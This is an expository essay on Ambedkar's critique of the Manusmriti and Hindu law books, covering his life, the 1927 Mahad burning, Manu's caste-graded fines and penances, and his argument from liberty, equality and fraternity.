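# Ambedkar's critique of Hindu scripture and dharmashastra as a moral foundation

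## Ambedkar, dharma and the Hindu law books

Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar (1891–1956) was an Indian lawyer, economist and politician who spent most of his adult life fighting caste. He held that Hinduism's old law books, above all the Manusmriti, give religious approval to a society in which birth decides rank, and that nobody can build a sound morality on them. He developed this argument over some thirty years in speeches, one famous pamphlet and many manuscripts that he never published. Readers need a few Sanskrit terms to follow it.

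### Dharma and where it comes from

*Dharma* is the Hindu word for right conduct, duty or law, though its meaning varies by text and period. A king who protects his subjects follows his dharma, and so does a son who performs his father's funeral rites. The word covers what an English speaker would divide among ethics, ritual and civil law, so a rule about inheritance and a rule about honesty can appear in the same book with much the same authority.

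Hindu tradition ranks *shruti* above *smriti* as a source of dharma and follows shruti where the two conflict. Shruti, "what is heard", is revealed scripture, meaning the Vedas. The oldest Veda, the Rigveda, is a collection of hymns to gods such as Indra and Varuna. Smriti, "what is remembered", is scripture that human teachers handed down, such as the epic Mahabharata.

The law books belong to smriti. Scholars call this literature *dharmashastra*, and it consists of Sanskrit treatises on what dharma requires, with commentaries on them. It includes the Yajnavalkya Smriti and the best-known law book, the Manusmriti. Tradition attributes the Manusmriti to Manu, the mythical ancestor of humankind, and historians usually date it to the early centuries CE. Ambedkar often wrote "the Shastras" for Hindu scripture in general, without specifying which level of scripture he meant. That can confuse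 readers, because a defender may answer a charge against the law books by saying they are only smriti, when Ambedkar was criticizing the Vedas as well.

Tradition also divides duties into two kinds. Common dharma (*sadharana-dharma*) is what everyone owes, such as telling the truth. Particular dharma (*vishesha-dharma*) depends on a person's position, relationships and circumstances. In the Bhagavad Gita, the dialogue on duty inside the Mahabharata, the warrior Arjuna shrinks from killing his kinsmen, and the god Krishna reminds him that a warrior's duty is to fight. Defenders and opponents of dharma can draw on the same books, with defenders citing the common duties and opponents the particular ones.

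### Varna, jati and the people below the ranks

The word "caste" refers to two different things. *Varna* is the fourfold ranking in the texts: Brahmins (priests and scholars), Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors), Vaishyas (traders and farmers) and Shudras, who are assigned to serve the other three. In the Purusha Sukta, a late hymn of the Rigveda, the four come from the mouth, arms, thighs and feet of a cosmic being. *Jati* is caste in practice, the thousands of groups that people are born into and that most members marry within. One jati is the Mahars of western India, whose hereditary village work included carrying messages and hauling away dead cattle.

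Ambedkar's first published work on the subject, which he read to an anthropology seminar at Columbia University in May 1916, tried to define caste. It now opens the collected edition, *Dr. Babasaheb Ambedkar Writings and Speeches* (1979). He examined four definitions then current and removed the features he considered inessential. Ideas of pollution, he argued, come from priestly ceremony and attach to caste only because priests hold the top rank. One definition treated the refusal to eat with outsiders as a cause of exclusiveness, but he argued that it was an effect. Another listed membership by birth and a ban on marrying out as separate marks of caste. He considered them the same fact, since a group whose members never marry out can gain members only by birth. This left endogamy, marriage within the group, as the defining feature of caste.

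The people whom other Hindus treated as untouchable come below all four varnas. Officials under British rule called them the Depressed Classes, and some writers called them Panchamas, a "fifth class". Ambedkar mostly wrote "Untouchables"; the usual word today is Dalits. *The Annihilation of Caste* (Ambedkar, 1936) gives several examples of how they were treated, one from a *Times of India* report of January 1928. High-caste villagers in the Indore district had given the Balais, an untouchable jati, a list of conditions for staying in their villages. Balai men were not to wear turbans with gold-lace borders. Balai women were not to wear gold or silver, and had to attend Hindu women in childbirth. All Balais had to work for whatever a Hindu chose to give. When the Balais refused, the high-caste villagers shut them out of the wells, kept their cattle from grazing and blocked the paths to their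 fields. Hundreds of Balais left for neighbouring states.

### Ambedkar's life and the burning at Mahad

Ambedkar came from a Mahar family. At school he was not allowed to touch the water tap, and he went thirsty when the school's servant, or peon, was not there to open it. He later described the rule as "no peon, no water", as the Supreme Court of India recounts in *Centenary of Dr. B.R. Ambedkar's enrolment as an advocate*. In 1913 the ruler of Baroda gave him a scholarship to Columbia. He then studied at the London School of Economics and trained as a barrister at Gray's Inn. His money ran out in 1917 and he went home, but he returned in 1920 to finish both courses. He became independent India's first law minister in 1947 and chaired the committee that drafted its constitution. In October 1956, weeks before his death, he converted to Buddhism.

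The most notorious act of his campaign took place at Mahad, a market town south of Bombay. In 1923 the Bombay legislature had resolved that untouchables could use publicly funded wells and tanks, and in 1924 the town's municipality agreed to open its reservoir, the Chawdar Tank. The resolution had no practical effect there until 20 March 1927, when Ambedkar led a conference of untouchables to drink from the tank. He estimated their number at 2,500, and his biographer Dhananjay Keer at about 10,000. A mob then attacked the delegates and wounded around twenty. Brahmin priests purified the reservoir by dipping 108 pots of curd, milk, cow-dung and cow-urine into it, although Muslims and Christians had already been drawing water there.

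Ambedkar called a second conference for Christmas Day. On 14 December a local judge barred him and his followers from the tank at the request of caste Hindus who claimed it as private property. The conference met anyway. On its first day a Brahmin ally, G. N. Sahasrabuddhe, read out passages from the Manusmriti on the treatment of Shudras, and the delegates burned the book. Two days later they agreed to put off any march to the tank until the court had ruled. Ambedkar eventually won the case because the Bombay High Court found that the caste Hindus had failed to prove their custom. He had hoped for more, but the court left open whether untouchability could be a lawful custom at all.

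Ambedkar printed the resolutions behind the burning in *The Revolt of the Untouchables*. One declares that all Hindus have the same social status from birth, that law needs the consent of the people, and that privileges resting on "the Vedas, Smritis and Puranas" (the Puranas are collections of myth and legend) are void without that consent. Another condemns the Manusmriti as "undeserving of being called a sacred book" and orders the burning of a copy. He explained that the delegates wanted to rebuild Hindu society on new foundations and would not let anyone draw on the shastras to do it. When he spoke to them that day, he was still speaking as a Hindu about the reform of Hindu society, but he said he would base his people's claims "on justice and humanity" rather than on the shastras. The editors of his collected writings reprint the speech in *Mahad Satyagraha Not for Water but to Establish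 Human Rights*.

Ambedkar dated the burning of the Manusmriti to 20 December, but newspaper reports from that week show clearly that it took place on the 25th. His version of the delegates' resolution mentions burning only the Manusmriti, while the version in the *Indian National Herald* adds "and such other books".

### The writings and how far to trust them

*Annihilation of Caste* is the most reliable text, because Ambedkar saw it through the press himself. He wrote it as a speech but never gave it. The Jat-Pat-Todak Mandal, a society of caste Hindus in Lahore who wanted to abolish caste, invited him to preside over its 1936 conference. He had written to its secretary, Sant Ram, that nobody could break up caste "without annihilating the religious notions" underneath it, and Sant Ram had asked him to explain this at length. The explanation alarmed the society. One organiser, Har Bhagwan,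 first asked him to leave out at least the word "Veda". He then complained that the attack on the morality of the sacred books was irrelevant, and threatened to postpone the conference indefinitely. Ambedkar replied that the disputed part was relevant because it discussed how to destroy caste, and that he would not "alter a comma". The society cancelled the conference. Ambedkar put the printed copies on sale in May, and 1,500 sold within two months. The second edition, of 1937, added M. K. Gandhi's criticisms and Ambedkar's reply.

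S. Anand, writing in *Outlook India* in 2016, pieced together the more complicated history of *Riddles in Hinduism* from the memoirs of Nanak Chand Rattu, a government typist who worked for Ambedkar in the evenings. Rattu recalled that Ambedkar began the book in January 1954 and finished it in November 1955. He had four press copies typed, for fear that a Hindu printer might lose or destroy one, and then held the book back while he looked for a photograph of Nehru at a Brahmin ceremony. Ambedkar died without a will. In January 1967 a new owner of the house where he had lived had his papers thrown into an open yard, and it rained that night. Officials then held the surviving papers for years. A Dalit lawyer sued to have the writings published, and in 1976 the state of Maharashtra set up a committee to publish them.

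The committee's editors never found the final manuscript of *Riddles*. They assembled the book from separate chapter drafts and published it in 1987. Protesters burned copies the following January, and the government withdrew the book. After Dalit counter-protests, the government restored the chapter on the gods Rama and Krishna, which had caused the most anger, and added a note disowning its views.

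*Philosophy of Hinduism* also appeared only after Ambedkar's death, in a volume published in 1987, according to the People's Archive of Rural India. Its text is in better shape. The editors of the third volume of the *Writings and Speeches* describe a bound typescript of 169 pages that seemed to them complete in itself, though probably one chapter of a larger planned work.

Communication scholar Scott Stroud's *Pragmatist riddles in Ambedkar's 'Riddles in Hinduism'* shows how unsettled the drafts were. Stroud examined one chapter in the Maharashtra archives and found that Ambedkar had numbered it 15, 23, 22, 23 and finally 22. The printed edition has two blanks where Ambedkar meant to quote John Dewey, the American philosopher who had taught him at Columbia. Stroud filled them by finding the bracketed passages in Ambedkar's copy of Dewey's *Democracy and Education*. He also found a sentence,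 typed and then struck out, about never treating another person mainly as a means.

Some of Ambedkar's harshest lines are in his least finished drafts. In the introduction to *Riddles*, in the fourth volume of the *Writings and Speeches*, he wonders why nobody has dared to ask how "these worthless books", the Vedas, came to be thought sacred. His manuscript breaks off before the main verb, and the editors supplied the words "have been made sacred and infallible", as well as two more words a few lines later. The view is certainly his, since he calls the Vedas worthless in a complete sentence just before. But the exact wording of such a draft is weak evidence, and so are its omissions, since he may have answered an objection in the copies that are lost. Where *Annihilation of Caste* makes the same point, it is the better source to quote.

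### The thesis in five claims

Ambedkar usually ran his case together into one indictment. It contains at least five claims, and they need different kinds of evidence:

1. In the Hindu law books, birth fixes a person's rank.
2. A Hindu who accepts the scriptures has no right to question them.
3. The scriptures consist of rules for particular acts, where a morality needs principles by which people can judge acts for themselves.
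4. Belief in the scriptures keeps caste going.
5. A sound morality therefore needs another basis.

Anyone can check what the law books say about rank or doubt by reading them, but the claim about belief is much harder to test because it concerns what millions of people think. Ambedkar's strongest version of it, that every Hindu believes in the sanctity of the Manusmriti "and obeys its injunctions", can't be literally true of a population that mostly could not read Sanskrit. Some of his own remarks also weaken the claim. In the 1916 paper he held that caste was older than Manu, who upheld and codified it, and that an institution has to be "perpetuated and fortified" before belief can become its foundation. At Mahad he told the delegates that caste Hindus kept them from the tank because they feared losing their superiority, not because they really thought the water would spoil. These remarks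 are compatible with the formula he sent to Lahore, since belief may sustain something it did not create, but they show he knew that caste had other supports.

Ambedkar's conclusion about morality could still hold even if hardly any Hindu had ever lived by the Manusmriti, because a code that ranks people by birth would still be a bad place to look for ethics. But his advice to reformers, that caste will not go until they have destroyed the authority of the law books, would be in doubt.

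## What the Manusmriti prescribes for each rank

Ambedkar's claim about birth and rank is the easiest of his five to check, because so many of the rules set down by Manu (the conventional name for the book's unknown author) refer to varna. Georg Bühler's 1886 English translation is online in Fordham University's *The Laws of Manu, c. 1500 BCE*, whose title dates the book far too early, and in IntraText's *Laws of Manu*. Bühler put brackets around words he supplied, and at least one dispute about the text depends on those words.

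### Work, learning and property

In the first chapter of the Manusmriti, the creator assigns work to each varna. Brahmins are to teach the Veda, perform sacrifices for others and accept gifts. Kshatriyas are to protect the people, and Vaishyas are to keep cattle, farm, trade and lend money. Members of all three also study the Veda, sacrifice and give gifts. Shudras are given one occupation, "to serve meekly" the other three (1.88–91). Manu calls the upper three varnas "twice-born" because they undergo an initiation that counts as a second birth, while a Shudra has "one birth only" (10.4).

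In hard times people may take the work of a lower rank. A Brahmin who cannot live by teaching may live as a Kshatriya, or failing that as a Vaishya (10.81–82). Nobody may take the work of a higher rank. If a man of low caste does so out of greed, the king is to confiscate his property and banish him (10.96). The king must also make Vaishyas and Shudras do their assigned work, since they would otherwise throw the world into confusion (8.418). A Shudra who can find no one to serve and whose family is starving may live by a craft, preferably one useful to the twice-born (10.99–100).

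A Brahmin may make any Shudra do servile work, "whether bought or unbought", and a Shudra remains in servitude even if his master frees him, because it is "innate in him" (8.413–414). The household he serves owes him a living that takes account of his ability, his effort and the number of his dependants. It also gives him its leftover food and old clothes (10.124–125).

All the twice-born may study the Veda, but only Brahmins may teach it (10.1). Manu restricts the study of his own book to people whose life rites, from conception to funeral, include sacred formulas (2.16). Shudras do not receive those rites (10.126), so the people the law treats worst have no right to read it. A Shudra can earn merit by imitating virtuous men, as long as he recites no sacred texts (10.127). If a Shudra "arrogantly teaches Brahmanas their duty", the king is to have hot oil poured into the Shudra's mouth and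 ears (8.272).

The rules on property are less clear than critics sometimes suggest. Manu clearly disapproved of Shudra wealth and gave it poor protection, but he did not ban it outright. Sanil (2023), in *Revisiting Inequality and Caste in State and Social Laws*, takes 8.416–417 to mean that no Shudra could own anything. In Bühler's version, 8.416 denies property to a wife, a son and a slave, and 8.417 lets a Brahmin seize the goods of "(his) Sudra (slave)". The bracketed words confine the second verse to slaves, and without them it could apply to Shudras in general. But Manu elsewhere assumes that Shudras own things. He says they should use their wealth to get through misfortune (11.34). He also tells them not to accumulate wealth, because a rich Shudra "gives pain to Brahmanas" (10.129), which he would hardly have done if they could own nothing.

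### Groups outside the varnas

Manu holds that there are four varnas and no fifth (10.4). He explains most other groups as the offspring of irregular unions and gives each an occupation. The Ambashthas, from a Brahmin father and a Vaishya mother, practise healing. The Nishadas, from a Brahmin father and a Shudra mother, catch fish. For Manu the worst mixture is a Shudra father with a Brahmin mother, whose children are the Chandalas, "the lowest of men" (10.8–12, 10.47–48). He was probably fitting existing tribes and trades into a scheme of only four varnas, since it is hard to believe that whole populations of fishermen and leather-workers began as the children of such unions. Ambedkar devoted a chapter of *Riddles in Hinduism* to Manu's explanation and called it "Manu's madness".

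Chandalas and another group, the Shvapakas, must live outside the village. They may own dogs and donkeys. They wear the clothes of the dead and iron jewellery, and eat from broken dishes. By day they may enter a village to work, wearing marks that the king prescribes, but at night they must stay out. They carry away the corpses of people without relatives and execute criminals, whose clothes and beds they may keep. They marry among themselves, and a man performing a religious duty must avoid them (10.51–56).

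That last rule matters for Ambedkar's theory because he had defined caste by marriage within the group. Manu punishes sex between varnas according to the offender's rank. A Shudra who has sex with a twice-born woman loses the offending organ and all his property, or his life if she was under a guardian's protection (8.374). A Brahmin who has sex with an unguarded Shudra woman pays 500 copper coins, called panas (8.385). Manu says adultery should be punished because it mixes the varnas, which "causes the destruction of everything" (8.353).

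### Fines, interest and penances

Some of the rules come as numerical scales, and these show the ranking most exactly.

| Rank | Fine for insulting a Brahmin (8.267) | Fine a Brahmin pays for insulting this rank (8.268) | Monthly interest on a loan (8.142) | Penance for killing a member, as a share of that for a Brahmin (11.127) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brahmin | 12 panas (8.269) | 12 panas (8.269) | 2% | the whole |
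| Kshatriya | 100 panas | 50 panas | 3% | one quarter |
| Vaishya | 150 or 200 panas | 25 panas | 4% | one eighth |
| Shudra | bodily punishment | 12 panas | 5% | one sixteenth |

Under the Manusmriti, a Brahmin who calls a Kshatriya a fool pays a fine of 50 panas. A Kshatriya who says the same to a Brahmin pays 100, though he would pay only 12 for saying it to another Kshatriya. If the two abuse each other, the Brahmin pays the "lowest amercement" and the Kshatriya the "middlemost" (8.276), which are 250 and 500 panas (8.138). Both fines are then five times as large, and the Kshatriya still pays double.

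Manu does not explain the jump. In Jha's translation, *Manusmriti with the Commentary of Medhatithi*, the early commentator Medhatithi takes 8.268 to cover every kind of abuse except accusations of grievous offences, which carry other penalties. The larger fines may apply to those accusations. He also applies the fines of 250 and 500 panas to a Vaishya and a Shudra who abuse each other, so the same two-to-one ratio applies between the two lowest ranks.

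A Brahmin pays more for insulting a Kshatriya than for insulting another Brahmin, so the fines do not fall steadily with the victim's rank, which helps the defence a little. He is also fined for abusing any Shudra. The later law book of Brihaspati, available in English on Sacred Texts, is harsher here, because under it a Brahmin commits no offence by abusing a Shudra "devoid of virtue". Brihaspati also states the principle behind the fines. When two people abuse each other, the one of lower caste pays double the ordinary fine and the one of higher caste pays half.

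The interest rates must refer to the borrower's rank, since Manu forbids Brahmins and Kshatriyas to lend at interest except in special circumstances (10.117). On 100 panas borrowed for a year, a Brahmin would owe 24 in simple interest and a Shudra 60. The rates depend on varna rather than the risk of default, so a prosperous Shudra could pay 5% a month while a Brahmin with nothing paid 2%. Rank also affects repayment. In the IntraText version, a debtor who cannot pay works off the debt if he is of the same caste as his creditor or a lower one, while a debtor of higher caste pays by instalments (8.177).

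The penances are religious acts that a killer performs to remove his guilt. Someone who unintentionally kills a Brahmin must live in a forest hut for twelve years, begging for food and carrying a dead man's skull as a banner (11.73, 11.90). The penance lasts three years for killing a Kshatriya and nine months for killing a virtuous Shudra. A Brahmin who kills a Shudra can instead do penance for six months, or give another Brahmin ten white cows and a bull (11.131). Manu classes killing a Brahmin as a mortal sin and killing anyone else as a minor offence, in the same list as atheism (11.55, 11.67).

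Critics often quote verse 11.132, which prescribes the same penance for killing a cat, a frog, a dog or a crow as for killing a Shudra. The next verse lets the killer of the animal live on milk for three days instead (11.133), so Manu did not treat the two deaths as equal.

### Theft and the common duties

For theft, the scale is reversed, and guilt increases with rank. Manu makes a Shudra's guilt eightfold, a Vaishya's sixteenfold, a Kshatriya's thirty-twofold and a Brahmin's sixty-fourfold, a hundredfold or 128-fold (8.337–338). Under the preceding verse, a king pays a thousand times a common man's fine for the same offence (8.336). Bühler's word in the theft rule is "guilt", but the rules before and after it concern fines, so the natural reading is that the penalty rises too.

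Manu also prescribes severe penalties for Brahmins. A Brahmin who sells milk sinks to the level of a Shudra in three days (10.92), and one who deliberately drinks a certain liquor must drink it again boiling hot until it has scalded his whole body (11.91).

The theft rule still depends on rank. Manu's multipliers apply to offenders "knowing the nature of the offence", which suggests that he expected more of people who knew better. But if penalties depended on knowledge, a learned Shudra would owe more than an ignorant Brahmin. Under Manu's scale he owes an eighth as much, and he would have had trouble becoming learned, since Manu kept him from the books. People were also born into their rank. This weakens a defender's comparison with the higher standard that modern law sets for officials and doctors, since people choose to become doctors.

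The heavier penalty also has a limit. A thief may lose a hand (8.322), but the king must never execute a Brahmin, whatever his crimes, and must instead banish him unhurt with all his property (8.380). The theft rule is therefore an exception to the pattern of lighter penalties for higher ranks, but birth still determines the penalty.

Some of Manu's rules apply equally to every rank. He sums up the law for all four varnas as not injuring creatures, telling the truth, not taking others' goods, purity and control of the senses (10.63). He also lets a witness lie to save a life, and he names a Shudra's life alongside a Brahmin's (8.104). These rules do not cancel the graded ones. A man who kills a Shudra breaks the common duty not to injure, but his penance is a sixteenth of what he would owe for killing a Brahmin.

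### Misquotation on both sides

Ambedkar's most serious error about the text is in *Annihilation of Caste*, where he wrote that the Manusmriti prescribes cutting out the tongue of a Shudra who recites the Veda, or pouring molten lead into the ears of one who hears it. The Manusmriti prescribes the loss of the tongue for a Shudra who grossly insults the twice-born (8.270), though not for one who insults a Vaishya (8.277), and hot oil for one who lectures Brahmins. The penalties for reciting and hearing the Veda come from an older law book, which tradition attributes to Gautama. Correcting the error does little to defend the law books as a whole, because Gautama's is one of them.

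Kawade's *Clearing of the Ground* (2021) describes the Manusmriti as the focal point of Ambedkar's inquiries into Brahmin literature. That focus exposes Ambedkar to the charge of judging a large tradition by one book. Kawade also quotes Ambedkar on his method in a later study of how untouchability began. Where no text gave a clear answer, Ambedkar wrote, the historian had to "divine what the texts conceal or suggest", and he called the result "a work of art even more than of history". A sceptic can reasonably discount such history, but the Manusmriti states its fines and penances explicitly.

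Some defenders also quote the Manusmriti selectively. They often cite 10.65, in which "a Sudra attains the rank of a Brahmana", as proof that good conduct could raise a person's varna. The preceding verse describes a rise through marriage over generations, not through conduct. If the daughter of a Brahmin man and a Shudra woman marries a Brahmin, and her female descendants do the same, the line reaches the top rank within seven generations (10.64). The original Shudra woman's rank does not change.

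### Description, command and creation

How strongly these verses support Ambedkar's critique depends on whether the Manusmriti describes a hierarchy that already existed, sets out commands, or sets out commands as part of a sacred order, which the creation story puts beyond human choice.

Mountstuart Elphinstone, a British governor of Bombay, defended a version of the descriptive reading in a history of India that is now on ibiblio. He argued that even if the Manusmriti depicted an ideal society, it must have incorporated the laws of the time, and any improvements must have come from opinions then current. This is plausible, though those opinions may have been held by only a few Brahmins. But it does not explain why the verses are written as commands. Manu tells the king what to do, how much to fine and whom never to execute, and orders to uphold customs would be unnecessary in a book that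 only recorded them.

The sacred reading rests on a much older text, the Purusha Sukta (Rigveda 10.90), in which the gods sacrifice a cosmic being and the four ranks come from his body. The rest of the world comes from him too, including the moon from his mind and the sun from his eye. Sanil, following the historian Shrirama, identifies the hymn as the first text to name all four ranks, and notes that it does not use the word *varna*. The hymn contains no fines and does not order anyone to serve anyone else. A defender can read it as a picture of cooperation, since a body needs all its parts, including its feet.

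Manu retells the story in 1.31 and then draws conclusions from it. The creator assigns the four occupations "in order to protect this universe" (1.87). Manu says that a man is purer above the navel and purest at the mouth, so the Brahmin, who came from the mouth, is "by right the lord of this whole creation" (1.92–93). When Ambedkar wrote in *Riddles* that the Purusha Sukta had made the Brahmins "the lords of the Earth", he was interpreting the hymn through Manu, since the hymn itself gives them the best part of the body but not lordship.

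Ambedkar's argument depends on the Manusmriti both giving commands and being sacred. A mere description would be evidence about ancient India, not a moral guide. If the commands were not sacred, later Hindus could repeal them like any old statute, and he would have had no reason to attack religion. He argued that religion itself approves the ranking, so the verses that best support him are those in which Manu cites the creation as his reason. A Brahmin may make a Shudra work because the creator made the Shudra "to be the slave of a Brahmana" (8.413). A Shudra who insults someone of higher rank is to have his tongue cut out, "for he is of low origin" (8.270).

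Some of the verses in the first chapter may be digressions. *Manusmṛti* (Yano, Ikari and Mahoney 2009), an electronic text keyed to Patrick Olivelle's 2005 edition, labels the passages on the four occupations and on the Brahmin's excellence "Excursus". But Hindus received the book with those passages in it, and a reformer who dropped them would still be left with 1.31, where the four varnas come out of the creator's body.

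## The standard by which Ambedkar judges a religion

Ambedkar's fullest explanation of why it is wrong to rank people by birth, as Manu did, is in *Philosophy of Hinduism*. He cannot have finished it before 1941, since he quotes a magazine article from January of that year. He meant to put Hinduism "on its trial to assess its worth" as a way of life.

### How a religion can stand trial

Ambedkar used "philosophy" to mean both a body of teachings and the use of reason to judge things. For him, a philosophy of religion therefore had to describe what a religion teaches and then judge it. To do this he needed a definition of religion, a statement of what Hinduism proposes, and a criterion for judging it.

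Ambedkar defined religion as "an ideal scheme of divine governance" that aims to make the social order a moral one. Anyone who accepts this definition has already agreed that a religion must be judged by the society it recommends, so much of his argument depends on it. Sampath (2020), in *A Commentary on Ambedkar's Posthumously Published "Philosophy of Hinduism"*, is sympathetic to the project but allows that some religions may aim at detachment from the world instead of justice. Ambedkar himself departed from the definition a few pages later, when he wrote that the idea of God "is not integral to Religion".

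He expected educated Hindus to try to avoid the trial. Some would say that religion does not matter much, but he replied that it governed what a Hindu ate, whom he married and what work he did. Others would say that all religions are good. He credited comparative religion with undermining the claim of any one revealed religion to be the only true one, but argued that this did not make all religions equally good. Religions have supported tyrants and have also helped to overthrow them, so one has to look at the ideal each one serves.

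Ambedkar took Hinduism's ideal from the Manusmriti, which he compared to a written constitution. One objection is that a law book is only smriti, which ranks below shruti, the Vedic texts. Ambedkar answered with a history taken from the scholar A. S. Altekar. In Altekar's account, Manu and some other lawgivers came to be honoured as *rishis*, the seers to whom tradition credits the Vedas. Theologians began to explain a smriti as the record of a lost Vedic text, and finally the commentator Kumarila ruled that where smriti and shruti conflict, people may follow either. If Altekar was right, shruti originally prevailed, and the law books later gained equal authority. Ambedkar added that turning to other scriptures would not help Hinduism's defenders, because the Purusha Sukta already ranks the four varnas and Krishna says in the Gita that he created them.

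### Why the standard changed

Ambedkar looked for his criterion in history because he thought revolutions in an institution show what people expect of it. He described two revolutions in religion. In the first, scientists took over astronomy, biology and most of medicine from the theologians. He welcomed this, but it only reduced the range of subjects that religion covered, while the second revolution changed religion itself.

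Ambedkar described religion as changing in two stages. In what he called "savage" society, a term common among anthropologists of the time, religion meant rites to protect life at moments such as birth, harvest and war. It had no god and no connection with morality until "civilized" society added both. The second change came between the ancient world and the modern one, and his account of it relied heavily on *The Religion of the Semites* by the Scottish scholar William Robertson Smith. An ancient god belonged to one people as its ancestor or king. He sent good harvests and fought its enemies, and people born into his worship were not free to criticise it. If the community prospered, people did not blame the god for one person's misery, and neighbours usually concluded that the sufferer had done something wrong. In the modern view, God created everyone, believers must be able to justify their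 belief in his commands, and the individual has replaced society as the centre of concern.

Ambedkar drew his two tests from this. Ancient people judged right and wrong by utility, by which he meant the good of society, while modern people judge by justice to the individual.

The history only weakly supports so broad a conclusion. Smith was writing about the ancient Semites, but Ambedkar applied his account to religion everywhere. A change of standard also does not show that the new standard is better, and Ambedkar admitted that people might dispute which was morally superior. Sampath (2021), in Part III of the same *Commentary*, goes further and treats the survival of caste as a sign that this revolution has failed to take place in Hinduism, but that assumes every religion ought to follow the same course. Ambedkar's argument survives these objections because he applied both tests, so a defender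 of Hinduism who rejects the modern test still has to show that the religion passes the ancient one.

### Justice as equality, liberty and fraternity

Ambedkar wrote that justice is "simply another name for liberty equality and fraternity", the slogan of the French Revolution. He credited the idea behind this to a "Professor Bergbon", evidently the French philosopher Henri Bergson. On this view, justice has always suggested equal treatment, and if all people share the same essence, they have a claim to the same basic rights and liberty.

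Manu's graded fines and penances are enough to show that he rejects equality, but Ambedkar found less familiar examples. Under Manu's rules, a judge tells a Brahmin witness to "declare" but threatens a Shudra witness with the guilt of every crime (8.88). The first part of a Shudra's name should express something contemptible (2.31). The later law book of Narada forbids anyone to enslave a person of higher varna, unless that person has abandoned the duties of his caste. Ambedkar pointed out that without this rule slavery would have been "a levelling force", since a Brahmin could have become the slave of an untouchable.

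The example that puzzled him most was renunciation, the last stage of life, in which a man gives up everything to seek God. The law treats a renouncer as dead and his heirs inherit at once, so a Shudra who renounced the world would hurt nobody but himself. Yet Manu writes of this stage only for the twice-born. Ambedkar guessed that Manu feared the question, "If I am equal before God why am I not equal on earth?" But his criticism of the rule relies on Manu's own teaching, not on the ideals of the French Revolution. Manu says that the sacraments purify people from sin and prepare them for union with the divine (2.26–28), and Ambedkar asked whether a Shudra did not need that too.

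Ambedkar followed the British political theorist Harold Laski in holding that liberty requires social equality, economic security and access to knowledge. Manu fixes a person's work before birth, regardless of ability or inclination. Ambedkar cited Plato's definition of a slave as someone who accepts from another the purposes that control his conduct, and a Shudra who must serve the other three varnas fits it well.

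Ambedkar was less convincing on wages and schooling. He described the rule about leftover food and old clothes as "a maximum wage law", but Manu sets no ceiling there. The verse against Shudras accumulating wealth (10.129) supports him better. On schooling, he corrected his earlier slip by citing Gautama, not Manu, for the punishment of molten lead. He then argued that the ban on studying the Veda grew into a ban on reading and writing in general. This is doubtful, because Brahmins taught the Veda mainly by recitation, and he himself says that traders taught their sons arithmetic and languages at home.

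Ambedkar, borrowing from John Stuart Mill, described fraternity as the feeling that makes other people's good matter to us as naturally as our own physical needs. He thought people come to feel like brothers by sharing births, weddings, funerals and meals, and that sermons about the children of God could not produce this feeling. Hindus of different castes shared none of these occasions. He mentioned coffee houses for Brahmins only, separate maternity homes for Brahmins, Marathas and Bhatias, charities that helped a single sub-caste of Brahmins, and separate places for burning the dead.

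This is vivid evidence about Hindus in his own day, but it counts against the Manusmriti only if religion caused the separation, which he asserted without much argument. In *The Hindu Social Order*, another unfinished work, he kept closer to the text. When boys of the three upper varnas begin their studies, Manu gives each a staff of different wood and length, reaching to the hair for a Brahmin, the forehead for a Kshatriya and the tip of the nose for a Vaishya (2.45–46). Ambedkar saw no purpose in such rules except to mark people as different. He traced them to the creation story, in which a Brahmin and a Kshatriya are not brothers because they came from different parts of a divine body.

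Ambedkar did not need all three parts of his case to succeed. He wrote that equality is the original notion and the other two grow out of it, so showing that Hinduism denies equality would have been enough. That is also the part of his case with the best textual evidence.

### Utility, and the good of one class

Ambedkar covered the test of utility in only a few pages. Mill had said that justice and utility need not conflict, and Ambedkar restated this as saying that what is unjust to the individual "cannot be useful to society". Ambedkar's claim is much stronger than Mill's, since things that need not conflict may still do so sometimes. It would also make the test of utility redundant.

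His practical arguments are better. Every civilized society divides labour, he wrote, but caste also divides the labourers and ranks them. It assigns work by parents' status instead of ability. It keeps people from moving to new trades as industry changes, which he thought caused much of India's unemployment. It reserves education for people who have learned to despise manual work and denies it to those who do that work. He also argued that because caste left fighting to the Kshatriyas, the whole country fell once they had lost a battle. This last claim covers many centuries of warfare, and he named no campaign to support it.

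Ambedkar argued that Hinduism fails both tests because it centres on "the class of Supermen called Brahmins" rather than on the individual or society. Manu declares that everything in the world belongs to the Brahmin (1.100), that service to Brahmins is the only work from which a Shudra will benefit (10.123), and that a Brahmin, "be he ignorant or learned, is a great divinity" (9.317). Ambedkar concluded that in Hinduism an act is right if it serves the interests of this class.

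This goes too far as a summary of Manu's ethics. The common duties bind Brahmins too, and some of Manu's penalties for them are severe. A safer claim is that Manu usually favours Brahmins when their interests conflict with those of other people. The verses support this charge, which is still a serious one.

### The argument step by step

Stripped of the history and the examples, the argument runs as follows:

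1. A religion proposes a way for people to live together, so people may judge it by that proposal.
2. The proper test is justice to the individual, or the good of society for anyone who prefers the older test.
3. Justice to the individual requires liberty, equality and fraternity.
4. The Manusmriti sets out Hinduism's proposal.
5. The proposal denies all three and harms society as well, because it puts one class first.
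6. Hinduism therefore fails both tests.

The second and third premises bring in a standard from outside the tradition, and the history of religion does little to justify it. *The Hindu Social Order* offers a better defence. There Ambedkar started from the idea that each person is an end in himself and that society exists to help individuals develop. He quoted the American historian Charles Beard, who accepted that people differ in strength and talent but defined moral equality as the belief that having more of either gives nobody a right to oppress others. Ambedkar argued that if every person is an end, liberty, equality and fraternity follow as the conditions in which a person can grow.

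He also wrote that nobody had disputed these essentials since the French Revolution, although many people had, including the Nazis, whom he discusses in *Philosophy of Hinduism*.

### The case for ranked duty

Pragyata's *The Limits of Equality* states the main objections of the opposing case clearly and bluntly, but it is an unsigned web essay with little scholarly authority, and its author thanks ChatGPT for making it possible. It calls egalitarianism "an 18th-century ideological response to European monarchy, feudalism, and Church authority". In the dharmic view, it argues, "justice is contextual, not abstract" and consists in harmony, which people achieve by acting according to their own nature (*svabhava*) and duty (*svadharma*). The essay says that "Dharma does not assign superiority—it assigns responsibility." On this account, Brahmins owe study and restraint, Kshatriyas owe defence,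 and householders must care for the labourers who depend on them. It adds that modern societies still leave waste removal and care work to much the same people as before, while the elite no longer owe them anything in return.

Some of these claims about the text are wrong. Manu calls the Brahmin the lord of all varnas (10.3), which is hard to read as anything but a claim of superiority. The author attributes exclusion to individuals failing to live up to the system, but Manu orders the Chandalas to live outside the village. If modern societies hide their own hierarchies, they fall short of equality, but that is no reason to give up equality as a standard.

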